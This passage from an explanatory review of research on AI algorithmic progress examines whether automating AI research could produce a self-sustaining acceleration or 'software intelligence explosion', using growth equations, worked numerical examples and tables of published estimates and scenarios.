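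They then trained LSTMs of several sizes, up to about 20 million parameters, and Transformers of up to about 29 million. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows. If both trends continue to about 10^22 FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage would reach 352-fold.

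The savings from one other improvement also grew with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with more compute spend most of it on larger models and little on more training text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wasted little compute at the scale where Kaplan's group had tested it but more at larger scales, and by 2023 the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements, which saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale, contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the published gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 per cent of that product.

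Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. In the latest version of the paper, the small-scale gain is just under 100-fold over eleven years, which matches the 1.5 figure, but the frontier gain is 2.1 times a year. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in total, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

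Because some algorithmic gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. If a developer trained larger and larger versions of the same Transformer, with no algorithmic improvements and compute growing at its historical rate, measured efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

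The evidence for the size of this effect is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The gap between LSTMs and Transformers widens within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But their LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold advantage depends on extending a curve across five orders of magnitude, and a small error in its slope would greatly change the result. They also found very little earlier research on scaling up LSTMs, and they concede that better settings might narrow the gap. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless write that it shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That word seems fair for rejecting the assumption that gains are equal at every scale, but not for any particular estimate of how unequal they are.

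### What would happen if compute stopped growing

The usual model writes capability as C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Researchers who know C and T can then calculate A as C/T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues set out an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. While A is below T, this is the same as the usual model. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute to use them on. Starting from A = 10 and T = 10, in arbitrary units, the two models give these results:

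| Change | Usual model, A × T | Extreme model, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| A and T both triple | 900 | 900 |
| Only T triples | 300 | 300 |
| Only A triples | 300 | 100 |

The models' predictions differ only when algorithms improve and compute doesn't. Training compute grew four- or fivefold a year over the period most of the estimates cover, so past trends can't easily show which model is right. If compute and algorithmic efficiency both tripled every year, a researcher would calculate threefold algorithmic progress under either model. If compute then stopped growing, capability would keep tripling every year in the usual model but stop growing in the extreme one. The difference matters for the software loop and for any attempt to slow AI by limiting compute.

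The extreme model is probably too extreme. According to Epoch AI, capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b also shows a large improvement at roughly constant compute, although the extreme model allows for this if algorithms still lagged behind compute in 2020. A realistic model would include some improvements that work at any scale and others that need more compute.

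Past progress may also make algorithms look more dependent on growing compute than they are, because developers chose what to work on while expecting compute to grow. A company that expects to have ten times the compute in two years has more reason to look for methods that work well at that scale than to perfect methods for its current one. Economists call this directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems doing their work, would look for improvements at the scale they already had, and might find more than the historical record suggests.

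Anson Ho suspects that large gains at constant compute are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. A partial answer, from directed technical change, is that the best-funded developers weren't looking very hard. But university researchers with small budgets have always had reason to look, and progress at small scale was still only a factor of about 1.5 a year. However, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2019, so there has been plenty of room for improvement even on a fixed and fairly modest target.

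Growing compute may be necessary to discover some improvements as well as to benefit from them. An algorithm that is slightly worse than its rivals in a small test could be much better in a large model, and a researcher who can run only small tests would discard it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Faster or more numerous researchers would produce more candidates, but they would still need enough compute for experiments to find out which ones work.

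## The condition under which AI research accelerates itself

More AI researchers would find more improvements, but progress keeps accelerating only if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists usually model this with an equation for the growth of ideas that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, as does Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

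### Jones's equation

With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, the equation is

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where Ȧ is the improvement per unit of time and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time will sometimes find the same improvement, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many improvements. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces 52 per cent more improvements.

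The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas early, and each idea, such as removing duplicated text from training data, can improve language models only once. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.6 and the research staff stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency cuts this growth rate by about a third.

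If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows. To keep growth constant, the number of researchers has to keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have normally needed ever more research effort to maintain steady progress.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run each system, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort R then grows in proportion to efficiency A, and putting A in place of R gives

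Ȧ = k × A^p, with p = 1 − β + λ

where k combines the constants. With human researchers the exponent on A was 1 − β, which is below 1. AI researchers add λ to it, so it exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show the same effect with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems. But the next doubling takes six papers, which two systems need three months to write, so progress slows. If the number of papers needed triples again, to 18, four systems will take four and a half months.

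If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows if it takes more.

Small differences in p have large effects. Suppose efficiency starts out growing threefold a year, so k is ln 3, or about 1.10. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate is k × 10^(p−1). With p = 1.3, that rate is 2.19, which corresponds to about ninefold growth a year (e^2.19).

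| | p = 0.7 | p = 1 | p = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: value of λ if β = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Growth per year at the start | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| Growth per year after a tenfold gain | 1.7× | 3× | 9× |
| Growth per year after a hundredfold gain | 1.3× | 3× | 79× |
| Time to a tenfold gain | 3.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| Time to a hundredfold gain | 9.0 years | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |
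| Singularity in the formula | never | never | after 3.0 years |

Each growth figure shows how much growth a year would bring if the rate at that moment held constant. With p = 1.3, efficiency in the formula reaches a hundred times its starting value after 2.3 years and infinity about nine months later. With p = 0.7, the growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, and efficiency still rises about 130-fold in ten years.

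Automation can also cause a large jump in speed without changing p. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute used to train a frontier model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. They guess that fully automating AI research might therefore cut the doubling time of efficiency from about six months to one or two. The larger workforce raises k, but whether the new pace lasts depends on p. If the doubling time fell to one month and p were 0.7, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in less than three years. By then, however, each doubling would take about eight months, longer than before automation.

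The jump could also be smaller than the number of copies suggests. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Two meanings of r

Writers on this subject use the letter r for two different numbers. In the growth formula Ȧ = kA^r, which Ord discusses, r is the exponent, called p here. Eth, Davidson and Tadepalli use r for the return to research, which is the percentage by which efficiency rises when cumulative research effort rises by one per cent. This return is λ/β in Jones's equation.

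Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain the return as the number of times efficiency doubles when the research input doubles. The return is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

When AI does all the research, the exponent and the return are related by

p − 1 = β × (return − 1)

so one is above 1 exactly when the other is. They are otherwise different numbers, except when β = 1. A return of 1.5 gives p = 1.3 if β is 0.6, but only 1.05 if β is 0.1. Starting from threefold growth a year, the formula then reaches infinity after 18 years instead of 3. An estimate of the return therefore shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how quickly, and mistaking it for the exponent can put the singularity many years too early.

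### Adding up the feedback loops

AI doesn't yet do all the research, and its contribution depends on how capable it is as well as how many copies people can run. Cunningham and colleagues' general rule for such cases is to trace every path by which higher efficiency today affects the rate of improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products. If the total is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows.

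Their basic model has two paths. Efficiency affects the rate of improvement directly, because past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The condition is

s + u × c > 1

where s is the elasticity of improvements to existing efficiency (1 − β in Jones's equation), u is their elasticity to AI capability, and c is the elasticity of capability to efficiency.

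With the invented values s = 0.4, c = 2 and u = 0.2, the total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and u rises to 0.35, the total is 1.1 and acceleration sustains itself. Nobody has a natural unit for capability, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the total, because a scale that doubles c halves u.

Equivalently, acceleration sustains itself if the return to research multiplied by q is above 1, where q is the percentage by which total research effort rises when efficiency rises by one per cent. In the model where AI does everything, q = 1, so any return above 1 is enough. If people or experiments still limit research and q is 0.5, the return must be above 2. Full automation is therefore not necessary, because a high return can make up for partial automation. It is also not sufficient, because growth slows down if q is 1 and the return is below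 1.

Any of these elasticities can change, so a system can cross the threshold and later fall below it, for example if experimental compute runs short.

Algorithmic efficiency can also accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's broader capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so AI might become superhuman at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds back other practical skills. Their condition for broad capability adds a term for how the benefit from better algorithms changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the original total is 1.1, but each one per cent gain in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capability by 0.2 per cent. The new total is 0.9, so algorithms accelerate but broad capability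 does not. The explosion would then be visible in the compute needed to train models, but much less so in the wider economy.

### How money can carry the system over the threshold

The analysis so far holds compute fixed. When revenue from AI also pays for more chips, several quantities, such as compute and algorithmic efficiency, accumulate at once and affect each other, so a single elasticity no longer describes the system.

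Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek solved this problem in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), NBER Working Paper 35155. They put the elasticities in a matrix that shows how a one per cent rise in each stock affects the yearly additions to every stock. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use this result.

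The earlier invented numbers give a small example with two stocks. Suppose that training compute raises capability as much as efficiency does, with an elasticity of 2. Suppose also that one per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.2 per cent, and that spending on new chips rises in proportion to revenue. The matrix is then:

| A one per cent rise in … | Effect on yearly efficiency gains | Effect on yearly additions to compute |
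|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| Training compute | +0.4% | +0.4% |

The software loop has a strength of 0.8 and the compute loop 0.4, so growth in either stock would slow if the other stayed fixed. Together, the loops can sustain an acceleration because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is about 1.05, which is above 1. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and compute by 0.62 per cent, yearly efficiency gains rise by about 1.05 per cent (0.8 + 0.62 × 0.4) and yearly additions to compute by about 0.65 per cent (0.4 + 0.62 × 0.4). Both flows rise by a larger percentage than the stocks they add to, so both growth rates go up.

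For their full model, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the eigenvalue condition to a sum of three terms:

u×c/(1−s) + y×(t+d) + y×c×(e+i)/(1−s) > 1

Here y is the elasticity of economic output to AI capability, and t and d are the elasticities of capability to training compute and to data. The elasticities of algorithmic improvements to experimental compute and to inference compute are e and i, where inference compute is the compute that runs finished models, including those working as AI researchers. The first term is the software loop. The second covers spending on training compute and data, and the third covers spending on experiments and on running AI researchers.

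In the example above, the software term is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the training compute term is 0.4. They add up to 1.07, which puts the system over the threshold, consistent with the eigenvalue. If y falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the sum is 0.97 and growth slows. But if some of the money also buys experimental compute, with e = 0.2, the third term adds 0.1 and brings the sum back to 1.07.

The second term doesn't include algorithmic efficiency at all. If it were above 1, the economy could accelerate AI just by buying more chips and data, even with no algorithmic progress. (The formula assumes this isn't already happening, and also that s is below 1.)

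Some loops are easier for people to interrupt than others, so it matters which one takes the system over the threshold. In the example where the sum is 1.07, it would fall to 0.67 if investors stopped paying for additional chips or a government stopped developers from buying them. Algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. If the software term alone were above 1, stopping chip purchases would not bring the system below the threshold.

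Estimating y is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, of whom nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. That suggests a weak loop through the economy as a whole. The output in the formula can also be one AI company's revenue, which has risen much faster. But revenue alone doesn't show how much an improvement in capability adds to developers' budgets, since investors supply most of the money.

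The formula also assumes that chips and data accumulate in proportion to output. It doesn't include how long that takes, and the authors expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. The economy might therefore be above the threshold for years before the effect became obvious.

### Estimates of the return to software research

If efficiency and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Steady growth requires the extra effort to exactly offset the rising difficulty. In Jones's equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so the return is λ/β. We can therefore calculate it without estimating λ and β separately, which would be much harder. If efficiency doubles every six months and research effort every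 twelve, the return is 2.

Eth and Davidson use this approach, drawing evidence on efficiency from several areas of machine learning and computer science. OpenAI, for example, found that the compute needed to run image recognition systems at a given level of performance fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. From all their evidence, Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, with substantial uncertainty. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which puts the return above 1.

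Other estimates are less encouraging for an explosion. *Estimating idea production*, a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, found a return of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the cumulative effort would then raise efficiency by a factor of 1.78, slightly less than the doubling needed. The threshold is only a little more than one standard error away, though, so the chess data don't exclude a return of 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, extend Eth and Davidson's work to the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. Tadepalli lists the published returns as follows:

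| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

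Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not independent. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the highest central estimate in the table, but they think that work on the question so far has used flawed data and models, and they want experiments instead.

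Counting only researchers is one serious flaw, because it credits them with all the progress that additional experimental compute helped them make. If experimental compute also grew several-fold a year, and faster than staff, then total research effort grew faster than the number of staff, and the return to that effort is lower than estimated. This error matters most for a software explosion, in which compute is fixed by definition.

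Eth and Davidson think their figures are too low, because measures of efficiency miss much of the progress in software. A new model may do things that no earlier model could do at any price. They say AI developers are generally more excited by a more powerful model than by a cheaper version of an old one, and use the most powerful model available in their own work. The argument is fair, but some of the new abilities came from larger training runs, so it is hard to say how much they should raise the estimated return to software research.

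### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation would make the same mistake with AI systems, treating enough copies of a mediocre system as equivalent to a brilliant one.

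Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on them per unit of compute. Most people use these words differently. Eth and Davidson, for example, would call an AI system more capable if it wrote better code, but Tadepalli counts that improvement as efficiency if the system could already write code and uses the same amount of compute.

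The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. If AI can do half of the tasks, research output stays limited even with unlimited compute, because people still have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task substitutes for another, output could rise to at most about 6 times what the human researchers would produce alone. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. One reason the limit rises so steeply is that the human researchers all move to the tasks that AI can't do.

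Greater capability alone isn't enough for AI research to accelerate itself either. If the available compute does the work of 1,000 researchers and the company also employs 1,000 people, research output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, because new abilities only spread the same compute over more tasks. To get more AI labour from the same chips, developers have to make AI run on less compute.

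Acceleration sustains itself only if the returns to efficiency and capability are both above 1, and the lower return determines how fast growth eventually accelerates or slows. AI never takes over every task in this model, but acceleration can continue if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimates the return to efficiency at 1.07. This is the logarithm of annual growth in efficiency (about 2.5 times) divided by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff (about 2.4 times). The main evidence on efficiency is how quickly prices have fallen for models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Prices are a suitable measure because the cost of running models determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run.

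Tadepalli estimates the return to capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If human working time in AI research is divided between short and long tasks as it is in METR's set of 96 tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute, and gets a return of 3.45. The weakest step is probably the assumption that software and research tasks chosen for testing models represent the real work of an AI company, including its longest projects.

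Tadepalli then varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulated combinations. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them, and only the return to capability was above 1 in another 37 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the combinations.

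The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model accelerates, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's figure of 2.5 times a year combines four estimates that disagree widely. Counting only falling prices would give a return of 1.36, while counting only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale would give about 0.1. The return also depends on its denominator, the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute in research effort and assume that effort has grown about threefold a year, which would lower Tadepalli's return from 1.07 to 0.84. A defensible change to either growth rate can therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

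The model also omits two factors that could change the answer in opposite directions. It treats an AI system that is much better than any person at choosing which research to pursue as only more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so its AI researchers never have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

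## How delays and shortages limit a self-sustaining acceleration

In Jones's equation, each improvement helps to produce the next one immediately. An AI company first has to test the improvement, build it into a new model, train that model and use it for research, which can take months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay to a model of AI research. In that model, the delay affects how fast an acceleration builds, but not whether it can sustain itself.

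### Burtsev's reproduction number

The reproduction number in this model is

R = χ × a / σ

where a is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives the development process, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make research 3 per cent more productive, but half of the gain gets lost in testing and training. If the same improvement uses up easy ideas and thereby lowers productivity by 1.2 per cent, R is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. Gains compound from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and die away when it is below 1.

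The share χ does not measure how autonomous the AI is. It can be high at a company whose staff quickly check and adopt the AI's ideas, and it is low for a fully autonomous system if most of the system's ideas fail their tests or never get into the next model.

If AI does all the research and capability means efficiency, R is the return to research, λ/β. If people or experiments still limit research, R is λ/β multiplied by q, as in the last section's condition. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold.

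Hiring more staff or buying more compute speeds up progress in this model without changing R. Doubling research effort makes improvements arrive twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. A company could therefore progress very quickly with R at 0.5, or slowly with R at 1.1. In practice, extra compute might also raise R, for example by letting a company test more of the AI's ideas. If AI revenue pays for the chips, buying them is part of the feedback loop.

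### How slowly an acceleration can start

Suppose a lucky discovery puts AI slightly ahead of its expected path. Without feedback, the lead would shrink, because the next ideas are harder to find. The rate at which it would shrink is the damping rate, d, which equals the speed of progress multiplied by σ. With feedback, and with R close to 1, the lead grows at a yearly rate of roughly

g = d × (R − 1) / (1 + d × R × τ)

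where τ is the delay in years. With R at 1.1, a delay of half a year and a damping rate of 1 a year, g is 0.1/1.55, or 0.0645. The lead takes 10.7 years to double. AI research could therefore pass the threshold years before anyone could tell the result from ordinary progress.

The lead grows slowly mainly because R is only slightly above 1. Even with no delay, it would take 6.9 years to double.

Doubling research effort doubles the damping rate, which makes the lead grow faster when R is above 1. The exact version of the formula gives these doubling times for a half-year delay:

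| Damping rate per year | Doubling time, R = 1.1 | Doubling time, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 7.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 | 4.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Unlimited | 3.6 years | 0.5 years |

In the last row, each development cycle takes half a year and multiplies the lead by R. Adding staff cannot make the lead grow faster than that. The company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

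### How long it lasts

R falls as ideas get harder to find. Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm, such as today's neural networks, has a limit that gets harder to approach the closer research comes to it. Near the limit, σ grows without bound, so R falls towards zero and the acceleration ends. A new paradigm could move the limit and start another acceleration, so there might be several accelerations with slower periods between them.

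To illustrate this, Burtsev uses a scale on which today's capability is 0 and the limit of the paradigm is 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. The baseline scenario has no feedback and reaches AGI in 24 years, roughly in line with surveys of experts. The other scenarios differ only in the potential gain in research productivity, *a*. The peak values of *R* follow from the model's formula.

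| Scenario | a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

These results are not forecasts because, as Burtsev acknowledges, no direct measurements constrain the rise in difficulty, how quickly χ increases, or the value of a. For example, the 72 years between AGI and superintelligence in the baseline come from assumptions about the shape of the difficulty curve and the positions of the two milestones.

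The scenarios show that little may change at the threshold itself. In the third one, R peaks at 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before AGI, yet superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier than in the baseline. Most of that difference can't be due to R exceeding 1, because the model's results change smoothly with a. If R had peaked at 0.99, the dates would have been nearly the same. Over a limited period, feedback just below the threshold has similar effects to feedback just above it.

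Chips never run short in these scenarios. In a separate calculation, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. If available compute is eight times what AGI needs when the software is ready, supply never causes a delay. If it is twice what AGI needs, superintelligence is delayed, and if it is three quarters, both AGI and superintelligence are delayed. R stays the same at each level of capability in this calculation, so a chip shortage can delay the use of better AI without weakening the feedback.

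### Laboratories that improve one another

An improvement at one laboratory can also help others, through published papers, shared software, staff who change jobs or access to one another's models. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each improvement at one leads to 0.4 of an improvement at the other. Every improvement then leads to 1.1 further improvements in total, which puts the two laboratories together above the threshold even though neither is above it alone.

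For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue, much as the last section did for efficiency and compute. Three further scenarios compare different kinds of competition:

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories with little exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
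| Open research with strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs with some exchange | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The rival blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort. The open group then takes the least time to reach superintelligence, even though it puts in the least effort and each of its members starts below the threshold. The numbers are again invented, but the matrix result doesn't depend on them. Because of that result, a company can't show that AI research as a whole is below the threshold by measuring only its own feedback.

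### Ord's theorem on generation times

With a fixed delay and a constant R, the lead in Burtsev's model grows at most exponentially. Ord asks what it would take for growth to reach a singularity when every trip round the feedback loop takes some time. The theorem has two conditions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds. Growth reaches a singularity if and only if

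- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time, and
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, and the gains from infinitely many rounds can still add up to a finite amount.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both. Suppose AIs do the research and keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

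If the generation times instead follow the first section's slower series of 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gains. That series divides the first generation time by n, the number of the round. Dividing by n^1.01 instead makes the sum finite, and growth then reaches a singularity even if the gains shrink to a half, a third, a quarter of the first one, and so on.

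If the first round took a year, that singularity would come about a hundred years after the start. The gains before then would be small for most practical purposes. Knowing whether a formula has a singularity therefore does little to help predict how much AI could improve in the next few years.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each generation of AI takes exactly a year, and successive generations improve efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, as in the first section's example of growth that reaches a singularity in month 24. But here there would be no singularity, because the generation time never falls, and only ten generations would have contributed after ten years.

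Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better way to pre-train models takes months. Redesigning the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds, but this software is only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An AI system that kept rewriting it without changing the model would probably soon run out of improvements.

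Ord therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the ordinary case. If each round multiplied capability by a constant factor, AI progress might go through these phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
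4. Capability approaches a limit, and growth slows down.

The theorem is a mathematical result, but the existence of a minimum generation time is an engineering judgement. That judgement seems safe, since training and testing a model must take some time, but nobody knows how low the minimum is. Ruling out a singularity would provide little reassurance if a cycle that now takes six months could fall to six days.

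### Can researchers replace experiments?

Shorter cycles don't help much if there aren't enough chips for the experiments. The better additional research labour can substitute for experimental compute, the less serious this shortage is. More careful researchers might design better experiments and learn more from small ones. But if they still have to test their ideas in large training runs, they will soon be waiting for chips.

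Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which companies raise the ratio of compute to labour. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. The difference is large when AI makes labour abundant. If compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important, the standard formula gives:

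| Research labour | Research effort, elasticity 0.5 | Research effort, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double research effort. A software explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. With an elasticity above 1, the condition from the previous section applies unchanged.

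They tried to estimate the elasticity from the wages, computing prices and spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024, though not every company in every year, and come to 27 observations. They got two opposite answers:

| What research needs besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments close in size to the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

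The first result suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes, and the second that labour can't replace experiments at all. The second elasticity is below zero, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Estimates of whether compute can substitute for research labour conflict because compute became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but a frontier training run needs four times as much of it, an experiment on that scale costs twice as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute rather than staff. If they need compute itself, they bought much more as its price fell, which makes compute a substitute for labour. If they need frontier experiments, they kept paying for them even though the cost rose faster than wages, which makes experiments and labour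 complements.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates. But the assumption also means that the number of frontier experiments that labs could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about research compute.

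The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements. Adding the size of training runs to the statistical analysis changed the estimate from 2.58 to about zero, though it should have changed little if compute alone mattered. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

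The evidence that some algorithms show their advantage only at scale is some reason to take the second estimate seriously. But AI systems doing research might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones much better than people can. They could then get more information from the same chips, and past spending by companies with human researchers wouldn't be a guide to how much more.

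### Missing data and uneven progress

A lack of good data could hold AI back even if researchers had all the compute they needed. Ord points out that existing training data contain little about many subjects, especially knowledge that people rarely put into words or that depends on a particular situation. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, so progress might stall on tasks whose answers it can't check.

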